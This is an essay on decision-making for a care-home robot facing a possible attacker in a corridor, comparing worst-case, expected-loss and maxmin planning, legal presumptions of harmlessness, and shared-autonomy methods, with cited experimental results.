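Suppose a person can walk at 1.5 metres per second and the robot can back away at 0.5. Over two seconds the person can close a gap of 2 metres, so a robot that assumes the worst has to stay at least that far from everyone. In a corridor 2 metres wide, it can't get past anybody. In a busy dining room, the 2-metre circles around people overlap until there is no way through and the robot stops, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. People get through crowds because they expect others to make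 room, whereas this robot plans as if everyone will step into its way.

Human drivers don't plan for the full worst case either. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars and found that the drivers often entered states that are unsafe under the full worst-case analysis.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that give an idea of how bad freezing can get. The robot had to pass one person coming straight towards it, or cross a crowd modelled on recordings of real pedestrians. The simulations compared a robot that made no allowance for errors in its predictions, one that always added the same safety margin, and one that adapted the margin to the situation.

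| Safety margin | Reached goal, one person | Collided, one person | Reached goal, crowd | Collided, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 96.4% | 38.8% |
| Fixed | 14% | 0% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Adaptive | 78% | 2% | 84.8% | 3.0% |

A fixed margin is less cautious than assuming the full worst case, but with one person in the way it still kept the robot from its goal in 86 of 100 runs. In the crowd it wasn't even the safest option, possibly because a robot that keeps stopping spends longer among the people it is trying to avoid.

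A safety controller based on reachability would also stop the robot from blocking the man in the corridor, because blocking him means standing where he could easily walk into the robot, and the controller is designed to keep it out of such places. A robot that treated every person as an opponent in this game would get out of an attacker's way. Worst-case methods suit a robot that can always do something safe, such as stopping or backing off. In the corridor, no action is safe for every intention the man might have, since even holding back has a loss of 100 if he attacks.

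### When a false alarm costs little

Assuming the worst can work well if the robot's response is mild enough. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that watches for people who are about to trip. If it sees a ball on the floor between a person and a couch, it supposes that the person is heading for the couch and simulates the walk several times, varying how much of the floor the person can see. If the simulated person hits the ball, the robot simulates its own moves until it finds one that prevents the accident. For example, it might drive up to the ball so that the person notices the robot and walks round both.

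In their experiments, Zapata and colleagues assumed that people always take the risky path. They ran the simulation 180 times with the robot, the ball and the person in different positions, and discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the other 167, the robot missed no dangers but raised 34 false alarms (20.35% of these runs). About four in ten of the dangers it detected were not real, and it raised a false alarm in roughly 30% of the safe runs.

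These false alarms are weak evidence about the assumption itself. Zapata and colleagues blame them mainly on inaccurate sizes in the robot's internal simulator and on noisy distance measurements, which could make the robot expect a collision when the person would just have missed the ball. The simulated person also walked straight towards the couch every time. Many real people would see the ball and step round it, and a robot that assumed they wouldn't would raise a false alarm for each of them. The perfect record on real dangers also slightly overstates how well the robot protects people, because it leaves out the 13 discarded runs, and a robot can't protect someone if it can't tell where they are going.

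Still, a false alarm does little harm here. When five people read while crossing a real room with a backpack in their way, the robot's approach surprised them to varying degrees, but all five carried on to their chair. The same error rate would be much more serious in the corridor. If the robot blocked 30% of harmless people there, its total loss over 10,000 encounters, one of them an attack, would be about 15,000, compared with 100 if it waited every time.

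### A worst case within limits

The robot doesn't have to choose between trusting a single value of p and ignoring p altogether. It can work with a range of values. In 1989 the decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, set out a rule for people who have several probability distributions in mind and no way to settle on one. For each action, they take the expected utility under every distribution and keep the lowest. Then they choose the action whose lowest value is highest. For the robot, which counts losses, this means choosing the action with the smallest value of:

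max over p from p_low to p_high of [p × loss if attacking + (1 − p) × loss if harmless]

This rule is the same as minimax when the range runs from 0 to 1, and the same as the expected-loss policy when the range is a single number. The table gives the highest expected loss of each action for two ranges.

| Action | p between 0.05 and 0.4 | p between 0.001 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 2 |
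| Warn | 24.6 | 2.18 |
| Block the path | 11 | 5.3 |
| Restrain by force | 38.5 | 39.97 |

So the robot blocks the man's path in the first case and waits in the second. Waiting, warning and blocking have their highest loss at the highest plausible value of p, because all three turn out worse if the man attacks. Restraint has its highest loss at the lowest plausible value, because it turns out worse if he is harmless. In effect, the robot treats him as dangerous when it considers waiting and as harmless when it considers restraining him. With these losses, it will restrain him only if the lowest plausible value of p is above two thirds, so a robot that knows very little about a man won't use force on him.

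A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, helps separate what the evidence supports from what pessimism adds. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. When p is between 0.001 and 0.02, waiting is the best action at every value, so the robot doesn't need a pessimistic rule to choose it. When p is between 0.05 and 0.4, blocking beats restraint at every value. Blocking does worse than warning at the bottom of that range, but the robot still blocks because the pessimistic rule uses the top of the range.

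Designers may use a range for p when they know they are missing information. For example, after both a camera and a microphone raise an alarm, p might be anywhere from 1.8% to 47%, depending on how often the two sensors' false alarms coincide. A designer who doesn't know that rate could give the robot the whole range, and the robot would block.

However, the robot's choice depends heavily on the top of the range. If the top rose from 0.02 to 0.03 in the second case, the robot would warn instead of waiting, and at 0.1 it would block. A designer who keeps widening the range to be safe ends up back at minimax, with a robot that blocks everyone.

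### How robots set the limits

Robotics has its own methods for deciding which possibilities to guard against. The experiments so far involve accidental collisions, not assaults.

A robot can adjust its caution according to how well its model predicts the person's behaviour. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this with β, a parameter from inverse planning that controls how efficiently people move in the model. They treat β as a measure of how far the robot should trust the model. If β is high, the person will probably take the direct route and the robot only has to avoid a narrow strip of floor, but if β is low, the person might go almost anywhere. Suppose the robot gives a high and a low β equal odds, and the person then makes a sidestep that had a probability of 2.5% under the high value and 12.5% under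 the low one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the high β falls from 50% to 17%. The robot's predictions then spread over a wider area, and it looks for a route with an estimated collision probability of at most 1%.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, adapting β made little difference. When they stepped round a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot generally kept further from them than robots with a fixed β, and it reached its own goal sooner.

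Tian and colleagues use the same idea inside the zero-sum game. Their robot car estimates whether another driver is giving way or pushing ahead, and how well either description fits. It ignores any manoeuvre with an estimated probability of 0.001 or less, then treats the driver as an opponent who can choose only from the rest. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, fewer manoeuvres are ruled out, and the car moves back towards guarding against the worst of all possible manoeuvres.

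In a simulated roundabout with a predictable driver, the safety controller was active for an average of 4.7 time steps per run, compared with 23.3 when the robot assumed the full worst case. With a distracted driver who didn't fit the model, the figures were 41.7 and 42.1, so the robot had correctly gone back to being cautious. It never collided, but each figure comes from only 20 runs, so its true collision rate could still be up to about 15%. Tian and colleagues got a more telling result when they made the robot trust its model without checking whether it fitted the driver. The robot then collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

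The designer can also set the limits by hand. In Christie and Losey's *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), the robot predicts what the person will do, then plans for the worst they might do within a set distance of that prediction. A number, λ, sets the distance. With λ at zero, the robot relies on the prediction. With no limit, a drone might do nothing except move away from people. In simulations, raising λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. Christie and Losey also tested their method with 24 people who walked around a room collecting Lego bricks while a small drone circled. The drone came within half a metre of the person significantly less often than with a rival method, and there was no significant difference in how many laps it completed. The rival method was another way of approximating the same kind of game, so the result doesn't show how much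 the limit itself contributed. The robot also can't use λ alone to detect when a person has stopped fitting the prediction.

The adaptive margin used by Gonzales and colleagues comes from *conformal risk control*, which sets limits based on past prediction errors. They simulate many encounters and compare how safe each move was with how safe the robot had predicted it would be. Then they find the smallest margin that the errors exceed by no more than a chosen amount on average. Suppose nine errors out of ten were 0.1, the tenth was 0.6, and the chosen amount is 0.01. The margin is then 0.5, because only the large error exceeds it, by 0.1, which averages to 0.01 over all ten. The real calculation also gives later errors more weight and corrects for small samples. Finally, they train a neural network to recognize which situations need a large margin.

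This method doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution, which helps when the errors come from human behaviour. But its guarantee covers only one time step at a time. If a robot has a 99% chance of staying safe at each of 80 independent steps, it has a 55% chance of breaking its safety rule at least once. The adaptive robot's rate of safety violations in the crowd simulations was 53.2%, although few of them ended in a collision. The method also needs plenty of past errors to learn from, and a care home will have very few records of attacks that the robot failed to predict.

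The adaptive methods have a deeper problem when used to detect violence, because they respond to *unexpected* movement. An attacker who walks straight to the wheelchair moves just like a man returning a footrest. He fits the model, so β stays high and the limits stay narrow until he raises his arm. A resident with Parkinson's disease may fit the model badly every time he crosses the room. If the robot is only trying not to bump into him, this does no harm, because the robot gives him more space. If it is looking for attacks, its uncertainty about him could raise the top of the range for p from 0.02 to 0.1. Under maxmin expected utility, that would be enough for the robot to block his path because he walks unusually.

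## When should a robot assume the best?

A robot that blocks a man because he walks unusually treats him unfairly. The obvious remedy is to give people the benefit of the doubt, which can mean three things. The robot might *believe* the best of the man, giving an attack a lower probability than the evidence supports. It might *presume* that he is harmless and act on that until it has enough evidence against him. Or it might *default to inaction* and stay out of the way whatever it believes.

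People confuse these three ideas because all three usually lead the robot to wait, but one can apply without the others. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a security guard, Jake, who sees a woman leave a department store and believes she stole the purse she is carrying. He lets her go because he hates the company he works for. A robot could do the reverse and step into a man's path while thinking him probably harmless, because blocking him has so little downside. Each idea therefore needs its own argument.

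### Believing well of people

The philosopher Basu thinks Jake wrongs the woman by what he believes, even though he never acts on it. In another of Basu's examples, Mark has been sober for eight months and comes home from a reception with wine on his sleeve that somebody else spilled. His partner Maria smells it, and he can tell from her face that she thinks he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but Basu thinks she owes him an apology.

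Friendship seems to require something similar. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud, quoted in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013), someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and never returned their calls. A good friend is "not blind to the data", but Stroud argues that they should question the story harder than a stranger would and try harder to find a kinder reading of it.

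The robot in the corridor has obligations to both people, and trusting the man more than the evidence supports puts the woman in the wheelchair at risk. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p of 0.3 that he intends to attack. If the robot gives him the benefit of the doubt and lowers p to 0.1, it still blocks his path. If it lowers p to 0.05, it only calls out. Calculated at p = 0.3, calling out instead of blocking raises the expected loss from a real attack by 12 and lowers the expected loss to a harmless man by 2.8.

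A more basic objection is that moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true. For this reason, Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, find it puzzling that a belief could wrong anyone, though they defend the possibility. The puzzle is worse for a robot that multiplies p by losses. The table already includes the harm of blocking an innocent man, as a loss of 5, so a robot that also lowers p to be fair to him counts that harm twice.

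A robot can do much of what Basu asks without using a false p. Basu argues that we need more evidence to settle on some beliefs about people than on others, just as a criminal court needs more evidence than someone judging a playground dispute. A robot with a p of 0.3 hasn't settled on the belief that the man is an attacker, and it doesn't need that belief to block him.

More fundamentally, Basu objects to predicting people at all. Sherlock Holmes annoys everyone he meets because he treats them as objects "to be studied, predicted, and managed", and a robot that uses inverse planning treats everyone in the corridor this way. Basu accepts that people sometimes license or even invite such treatment, and residents who want protection from each other may do so. Predicting people from group statistics is harder to excuse. At a conference dinner, a guest mistakes a brown-skinned philosopher for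 a waiter because most of the brown-skinned people there are waiters. Basu thinks this wrongs the philosopher even if the statistics are right.

A designer could respond by leaving a resident's diagnosis out of the calculation. If the diagnosis had doubled the odds of an attack, leaving it out would lower the estimated probability p from 0.3 to about 0.18, and the robot would still block. Leaving it out would make the outcome worse only where it changed the robot's action.

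The most useful habit of Stroud's good friend is looking harder for innocent explanations. For a robot, that means adding hypotheses such as play or rehearsal, which can make p more accurate. *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* gives a similar example of a man listening to a friend's bad poetry. Because he is looking for its strengths, he may notice a metaphor that really is clever and that a stranger would miss. The robot can also ask the man what he is doing. If he calls back that he is returning her footrest, the robot should give his answer some weight, although an attacker could say the same.

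### Presuming that someone is harmless

Soldiers often can't tell whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States never joined that treaty, and its military manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023), a post on West Point's Articles of War blog, reports that leading experts had called that denial a "clear error".

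In July 2023, the Department of Defense changed the manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. But this presumption may not protect many people in practice. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since it gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm.

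The argument for presuming that someone is a civilian is that ordinary life in a war zone looks suspicious. In *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025), Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan point out that people often can't leave a city under attack and can't stay indoors for the whole war. Some carry guns or run when they see soldiers. If that were enough to make them targets, civilian status wouldn't protect them. Care-home residents can't avoid each other either, and many use things that could serve as weapons, such as canes, walkers and wheelchairs with removable metal parts.

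Lawyers disagree about how much doubt it takes to protect someone. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan describe one state that applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", and another that weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt would reverse the presumption for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting, if they voluntarily put themselves in a position that raises that doubt. In the corridor, the man who raised the footrest would then bear the risk of being misread. That seems harsh if he raised it because he has dementia and is frightened, since he hardly chose to look dangerous.

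The same body of law gives enemy soldiers much less benefit of the doubt. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that a soldier who wants to surrender has to express that intention clearly, and that the other side has no duty to guess at it. The soldier is already a target because of his uniform, but nothing makes a care-home resident a target, so the law's treatment of civilians is the better model for how a robot should treat residents.

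A presumption of harmlessness differs from assuming the best because evidence can overturn it. Robert Lawless, in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption's Durability*, explains that a legal presumption comes with a *burden of persuasion*, which determines who has to produce the evidence, and a *burden of proof*, which determines how convincing it has to be. In an American criminal trial, the jury presumes the defendant innocent but can still convict if the prosecution persuades it of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the corridor, the man doesn't have to show that he is harmless, but the robot may act once it has enough evidence that he isn't.

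The difference is large even when attacks are rare. Suppose two robots face the million situations from earlier, 100 of them attacks, with the same camera and microphone as before. One always waits, while the other presumes that everyone is harmless but blocks when both alarms sound.

| Policy | Loss from attacks | Loss from harmless situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
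| Block after two alarms | 2,800 | 500 | 3,300 |
| Always block | 2,000 | 4,999,500 | 5,001,500 |

The robot that presumes people are harmless has a third of the total loss of the robot that always waits, and it blocks only about 100 of the 999,900 harmless people. This result depends on the camera and microphone making mistakes independently. If half of the camera's false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the microphone, the robot blocks about 5,000 harmless people and its total loss rises to about 27,800, which is worse than always waiting. Two alarms would then be too little evidence to overturn the presumption.

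*To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, by Kobi Leins and Helen Durham in Articles of War, quotes guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross that makes the necessary level of certainty depend on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. For example, Lawless thinks that a squad leader in an intense fight may need fairly little evidence, whereas officers who have time to plan a strike from aerial surveillance need much more. Lawless also sees a danger that, in the fastest situations, this flexibility could make the presumption so weak that it barely counts as one.

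In the corridor, the robot must also decide quickly, but it has milder options than shooting. Seizing the man by mistake would do much more harm than shouting to him by mistake, so evidence that is far too weak to justify seizing him could still justify a shout.

### First, do no harm

The medical maxim "first, do no harm" can support inaction without any assumption about what the man intends. Many people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to prevent an equal injury. If the robot wrestles a harmless man to the floor, it has injured him, but if it waits and he hits the other resident, he is the one who has injured her. There is also a practical argument for waiting, since a machine that understands little of what is going on can easily make things worse.

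The loss table ignores this distinction, but one can add it. Let *w* be how many times worse it is for the robot to harm an innocent person than to allow the same harm, and multiply the losses in the harmless column by it. At p = 0.3 the expected losses become:

- Wait: 30
- Warn: 18 + 0.7w
- Block the path: 6 + 3.5w
- Restrain by force: 3 + 28w

Blocking is best when w is between 1 and about 4.3, warning is best from there to about 17, and waiting is best only above that. Someone could reasonably think that doing harm is five times as bad as allowing it, in which case the robot should warn instead of block. A w above 17 is much harder to defend, especially for a robot whose job includes looking after the woman in the wheelchair. Like a nurse, the robot would have a duty to protect her, so it couldn't excuse standing by on the grounds that it hadn't hurt anyone.

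So the maxim is a strong reason against physically restraining someone, but hardly a reason against shouting. A rule of total inaction makes no distinction between the two.

### A robot with no life to lose

Another argument for holding back applies only to machines. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives several reasons why armed robots might one day behave better in war than soldiers do. One is that they could act conservatively, because a robot that is unsure of its target has no need to protect itself by shooting first. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

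1. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early because they fear for their lives.
2. A robot does not need to protect itself.
3. So a robot can accept the risk of being attacked and wait until it is certain.

The premise about fear is plausible, but Arkin offers little evidence for it. He quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria are "always latent in combat". He also relies on a 2006 US Army report in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. The report links mistreatment with anger, heavy combat and the loss of a team member. None of the findings Arkin lists concerns frightened soldiers firing too soon.

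Arkin cites interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure. If it is right, many soldiers in mortal danger don't shoot at all. Still, the argument depends only on fear making some people shoot too soon, and it is easy to believe that it does. The customs officer nearly shot a man for opening his glove compartment, when a robot in the officer's place could have risked waiting another second.

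The premise about self-protection is stronger because nobody has to build a robot that puts its own survival first. A wrecked robot costs money and can't help the next person, but these are small losses compared with a human life.

The conclusion also needs two further assumptions. Waiting has to bring better evidence while there is still time to use it, and the robot has to be the one harmed if waiting is a mistake. In the corridor, the robot would become certain too late to act, and the footrest would hit the other resident, not the robot. Suppose the robot has ten encounters like this one, and three of them are attacks.

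| Action | Loss from 3 attacks | Loss from 7 harmless encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Warn | 180 | 7 | 187 |
| Block the path | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Restrain by force | 30 | 280 | 310 |

If a robot assumes the best about ten people and seven of them are harmless, the other three each severely injure someone. The total harm is 300 if the robot waits and 95 if it blocks. We admire a soldier who holds his fire when in doubt because he takes the risk himself, but a robot that waits puts someone else at risk.

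Arkin's conclusion holds if the man is walking towards the robot and nobody else is near. If a smashed robot counts as a loss of 2, waiting leads to a total loss of 6 over the ten encounters, while even shouting at the seven harmless men would lead to a loss of 7. Arkin's designs apply this patience by requiring the robot to reach a threshold of certainty before it uses lethal force.

When a third person is in danger, the robot being expendable is a better reason to block than to wait. The robot can step between the two residents and take the blow, but a care worker who did so might be hurt, so blocking would have a higher loss for her than the robot's 20. Similarly, a military robot could drive up to a suspicious car and look inside, which may settle the question sooner than watching from a distance.

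### When waiting is the better choice

With the losses in the table, the robot should wait whenever p is below about 2%, as it is for nearly everyone the robot meets. Where 1 situation in 10,000 is an attack, p is still only 0.9% for a man who has set off one good alarm, so the robot should wait then too. In such a place, a robot that assumes the best will nearly always do the right thing. It goes wrong when there is strong evidence of an attack, because it keeps waiting.

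Waiting can also be right at a much higher p if a mistake does little damage. Suppose the man is carrying a rolled-up newspaper instead of a footrest, there is a 30% chance that he will swat the other resident with it, and a swat counts as a loss of 5. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1.5. Warning him has an expected loss of 1.6 if it still stops four swats in ten, and blocking him has an expected loss of at least 3.5, because the harmless cases alone contribute that much. The robot can let him pass and step in afterwards if he swats the other resident.

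Other protectors have a similar effect. If a care worker is standing next to the wheelchair and would stop 19 attacks out of 20, the loss from ignoring an attack with the footrest falls from 100 to 5, and the robot should again leave the man alone. But she may not react, either because she is looking at her phone or because she has seen him and assumed that the robot would deal with it. With these numbers, a 1% chance that she won't react is enough to make calling out slightly better than waiting, even without counting the chance that the shout makes her look up.

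## How should a robot act on its best available model?

A 1% chance that a care worker won't react can change what the robot should do. The most-likely policy ignores less likely outcomes like this one, so in the corridor at p = 0.3 it waits, whereas the expected-loss policy counts them and blocks the man's path. The corridor example involves a single choice, but a real robot chooses again many times a second, and everything the man does in the meantime changes p. The robot therefore also has to weigh acting now against learning more first.

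### Settling on one goal

Roboticists have mostly studied this problem with people who want help. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what they are reaching for and assists. The usual method, *predict-then-act*, is the most-likely policy with a confidence threshold. The robot estimates the probability of each goal, waits until one is probable enough, and then helps with that goal as if it were certain.

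A robot that waits until it is confident of a person's goal may help too late to be useful. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) found this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, where people used a robot arm to pick up food. The predict-then-act robot took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and by then the users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. The robot helped for only 31% of the time.

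In the corridor, a robot with a threshold of 0.8 would do nothing at p = 0.3. To raise p to 0.8, it would need to see something about nine times as probable from an attacker as from a harmless man, and the first such evidence might be the man swinging the footrest down.

Predict-then-act works better when the help is weak. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that uses a language model to suggest what the user might want next. When the probability of one goal passes 0.8, the robot contributes 10% of the movement. It caps the probability of any goal at 0.95, and it doesn't help if the user's movements fit none of the suggested goals. Eleven of 12 participants preferred it to three alternatives. One of those alternatives took over completely once it had settled on a goal, and users said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". A wrong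 guess matters little if the user can push past it, but a robot that contributes only 10% of the movement can't restrain someone.

### Acting on the whole distribution

The alternative is to plan with all the probabilities at once. The standard framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It describes a situation by its possible states, some of them hidden, together with the available actions, what the robot might observe after each action, and what everything costs. The man's position is visible and his intention is hidden. The robot plans from its *belief*, which is its probability for each hidden state and in the corridor is simply p:

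V*(b) = min over plans of the expected total cost, starting from belief b

A plan here is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, such as "call out, then block him if he keeps coming". The calculation therefore accounts for what the robot will learn and what may go wrong while it is learning. But there are so many possible plans that a robot moving through continuous space generally can't find the best one.

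Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*:

1. For each goal, the robot works out what every action would cost if it knew that this was the goal and acted perfectly from then on.
2. It updates the probability of each goal from the user's latest joystick movement, using Bayes' rule.
3. It averages the costs from step 1, weighted by those probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the lowest average and starts again, 50 times a second.

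In symbols, with b(g) for the probability of goal g:

Q(b, action) = sum over goals of b(g) × Q_g(action)

If there are three bites of food on a plate, the robot can turn the fork downwards and move it towards the plate before it knows which bite the user wants, because both movements help with all three. If the hand is midway between two objects and no movement helps with both, the robot waits to help until the user favors one.

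The method averages how bad each action's possible outcomes would be, rather than averaging the movements themselves. If a user steers left around a post and the robot would steer right, averaging the two movements would steer them into the post. Similarly, applying three-tenths of a restraint is not a sensible response to p = 0.3.

In step 2, the robot must count only the user's own actions as evidence. If it pulls the arm towards a cup and then treats the arm's approach as evidence that the user wants the cup, its own action will make it more confident in its guess. Similarly, a robot that crowds a man towards a wheelchair could mistake the movement it caused for evidence of his intent.

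The weakness is in step 1, which assumes that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next action. Under that assumption, the robot never has a reason to act just to learn the goal, and Javdani and colleagues say the method does badly where a robot needs to gather information. They think this rarely matters with a joystick, since the user constantly supplies information.

### What users thought

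Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with predict-then-act in three experiments. In the simplest, ten people with robotics experience used each method once to pick up each of three objects. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less, but they felt less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), although with so few people this could be chance. One participant got faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) made the same complaint about shared control.

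Picking up food was harder, because the joystick controlled only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time. Twenty-two people made five attempts with each of four methods. They succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with predict-then-act or no help. With hindsight optimisation they took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than the predict-then-act robot took to start helping. This time they ranked hindsight optimisation above predict-then-act, even though they again felt less in control. A fully autonomous robot was faster still, but it chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

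In the third experiment, 26 people tied ribbons round boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The predict-then-act robot committed to stamping a box once it was 50% sure which one the person was working on, and didn't check again until it had finished. Coming within 8 centimetres of the person's hand counted as a collision, and the robot's hand was that close 0.44% of the time. With hindsight optimisation there were no collisions, but the job took longer (65.9 seconds against 60.6). People gave lower ratings when there had been a collision, but apart from that the method made no detectable difference to the ratings.

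So people accepted a robot that acted on an uncertain guess when the task was tedious and the help came early. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues later trained a system that uses every goal's probability to decide how strongly to help (*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, 2026). Twelve people steering a cursor hit their target in 98.3% of attempts with this system, compared with 92.5% with the best of the other automatic systems. Those systems also differed from it in several other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using every goal's probability.

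### From joysticks to violence

An action that has little downside under every hypothesis is worth taking before the robot knows which hypothesis is true. Turning the fork downwards is one example, and moving a metre closer to the wheelchair in the corridor is another. If the man attacks, the robot can reach him sooner, and if he is harmless, the robot is barely in his way.

The joystick and corridor cases differ in many other ways. A person using a joystick wants the robot to work out their goal and can correct a wrong guess by pushing the other way, whereas an attacker may try to hide his goal. The robot is also helping the joystick user whose goal it infers, but in the corridor it may have to act against that person for someone else's sake.

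In shared autonomy, standing back usually does little harm because the user can finish the task alone. Farhadi and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the best amount of help falls as the robot becomes less certain of the goal. But the woman in the wheelchair may not be able to take over if the robot stands back. A robot that did less whenever it was less certain would protect her least when p was near one half.

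### Looking before acting

If the robot could learn the man's intention with certainty, it would restrain him if he was attacking (a loss of 10) and leave him alone if he wasn't (a loss of 0). Its expected loss would then be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, compared with 9.5 for blocking him without knowing. Decision theorists call the difference, 6.5, the *value of perfect information*. It is large because the best responses to the two intentions are so different. Similarly, in a formula from Farhadi and colleagues, the loss from not knowing the goal grows with the square of how far apart the best levels of help are, and it is zero if the same help is best for every goal.

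But looking takes time. Let q be the probability that a real attack lands before the robot has finished looking. The expected loss is then:

0.3 × [q × 100 + (1 − q) × 10] = 3 + 27q

This is below 9.5 only if q is below about 0.24. If an attacker would be equally likely to strike at any moment in the next four seconds, a one-second look is slightly too long, because it gives q = 0.25.

A real look won't settle the matter either. The table compares three things the robot might learn.

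| What the look reveals | Expected loss if it takes no time | Worth it if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he slows down within reach | 9.5 | Never |
| His intention, with 95% accuracy | 5.75 | 0.15 |
| His intention, for certain | 3 | 0.24 |

The first row uses the earlier cue, that 20% of attackers and 80% of harmless men slow down as they come within reach. If the man slows down, p falls to about 0.10, and if he doesn't, it rises to 0.63. The cue changes p a lot, but blocking is the best action in both cases, so seeing it doesn't help the robot. In the second row, the look correctly identifies 95% of attackers and 95% of harmless men, and the robot restrains anyone who seems to be attacking. Even if looking has no downside, some loss remains, because the robot will sometimes seize a harmless man or let an attacker past.

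Hindsight optimisation can go badly wrong here because it assumes that waiting will always reveal the person's intention. Suppose a real attacker has a 15% chance of striking during each second the robot waits. Waiting one second then scores 3 + 27 × 0.15 = 7.05, which is better than the 9.5 for blocking because lower scores are better. The robot therefore waits, even if it will learn almost nothing in that second. A second later the scores are about the same, so it waits again. After five seconds, there is a 56% chance that a real attacker would have struck.

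### Protecting and finding out at once

The robot can gather evidence and act at the same time. If it calls out to the man, some attackers will give up, and the way he responds is evidence of his intent. Calling out has an expected loss of 18.7 in the loss table, but only because the robot does nothing afterward in that case. Suppose instead that the robot calls out and then blocks the man if he keeps coming, that 40% of attackers give up, as before, and that 80% of harmless men stop or answer.

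- If he is attacking: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12
- If he is harmless: 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2
- Expected loss: 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5

That is little more than half the expected loss of blocking him straight away. If an attacker who ignores the shout has probability q of striking before the robot can block him, the expected loss becomes 5 + 14.4q, which is still lower than that of blocking at once as long as q is below about 0.31. Calling out can therefore justify a longer delay than a perfect but silent look, even though it reveals much less, because it prevents some attacks.

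An attacker might pretend to give up and then carry on. If a quarter of those who seemed to give up did this, and the robot failed to stop any of them, the expected loss with no delay would rise from 5 to 8. Calling out first would still be the better plan. It would not be better if the man were already within arm's reach of the wheelchair, because q would then be close to 1.

### The robot that kept changing course

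A robot that can change its decision many times a second can do so too often. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. Robot A had to reach a goal while another robot drove towards a virtual hole in the floor. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead and scored how dangerous each would be for everyone. A could save the other robot by moving into its path, which made the other robot swerve.

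When only one robot was in danger, A saved it every time. When two robots headed for the hole together, A saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post that A had time to save one robot, but would set off towards it, detect the danger to the other and turn round.

Robot A had no memory of what it had just decided. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) call the obvious fix, making it stick to its first choice, "just as bad" in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, the slides for a later talk. A robot that can't change its decision will keep guarding someone after the danger to them has passed.

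A better fix is for the robot to account for the time it takes to turn round. Suppose it is midway between two residents, can reach either in 2 seconds, and both attacks will land after 3 seconds. If it heads for one resident and turns back after 0.6 seconds, it needs another 0.6 seconds to return to the middle and 2 more to reach the second resident, so it arrives at 3.2 seconds and saves nobody. A planner that counts this time won't turn back because one probability has risen by 0.01. But if the first attacker drops his weapon after 0.4 seconds, the robot should turn back, because it can still reach the second resident at 2.8 seconds.

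None of this settles whom a robot should save when the dangers are equal. In the experiment, small differences in position and timing determined who was saved. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a grid of 25 squares. One of the two simulated people never fell into the hole and the other sometimes did, because of where the robot's first move took it and not because anyone had decided that one person mattered more.

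### Safety filters that allow for learning

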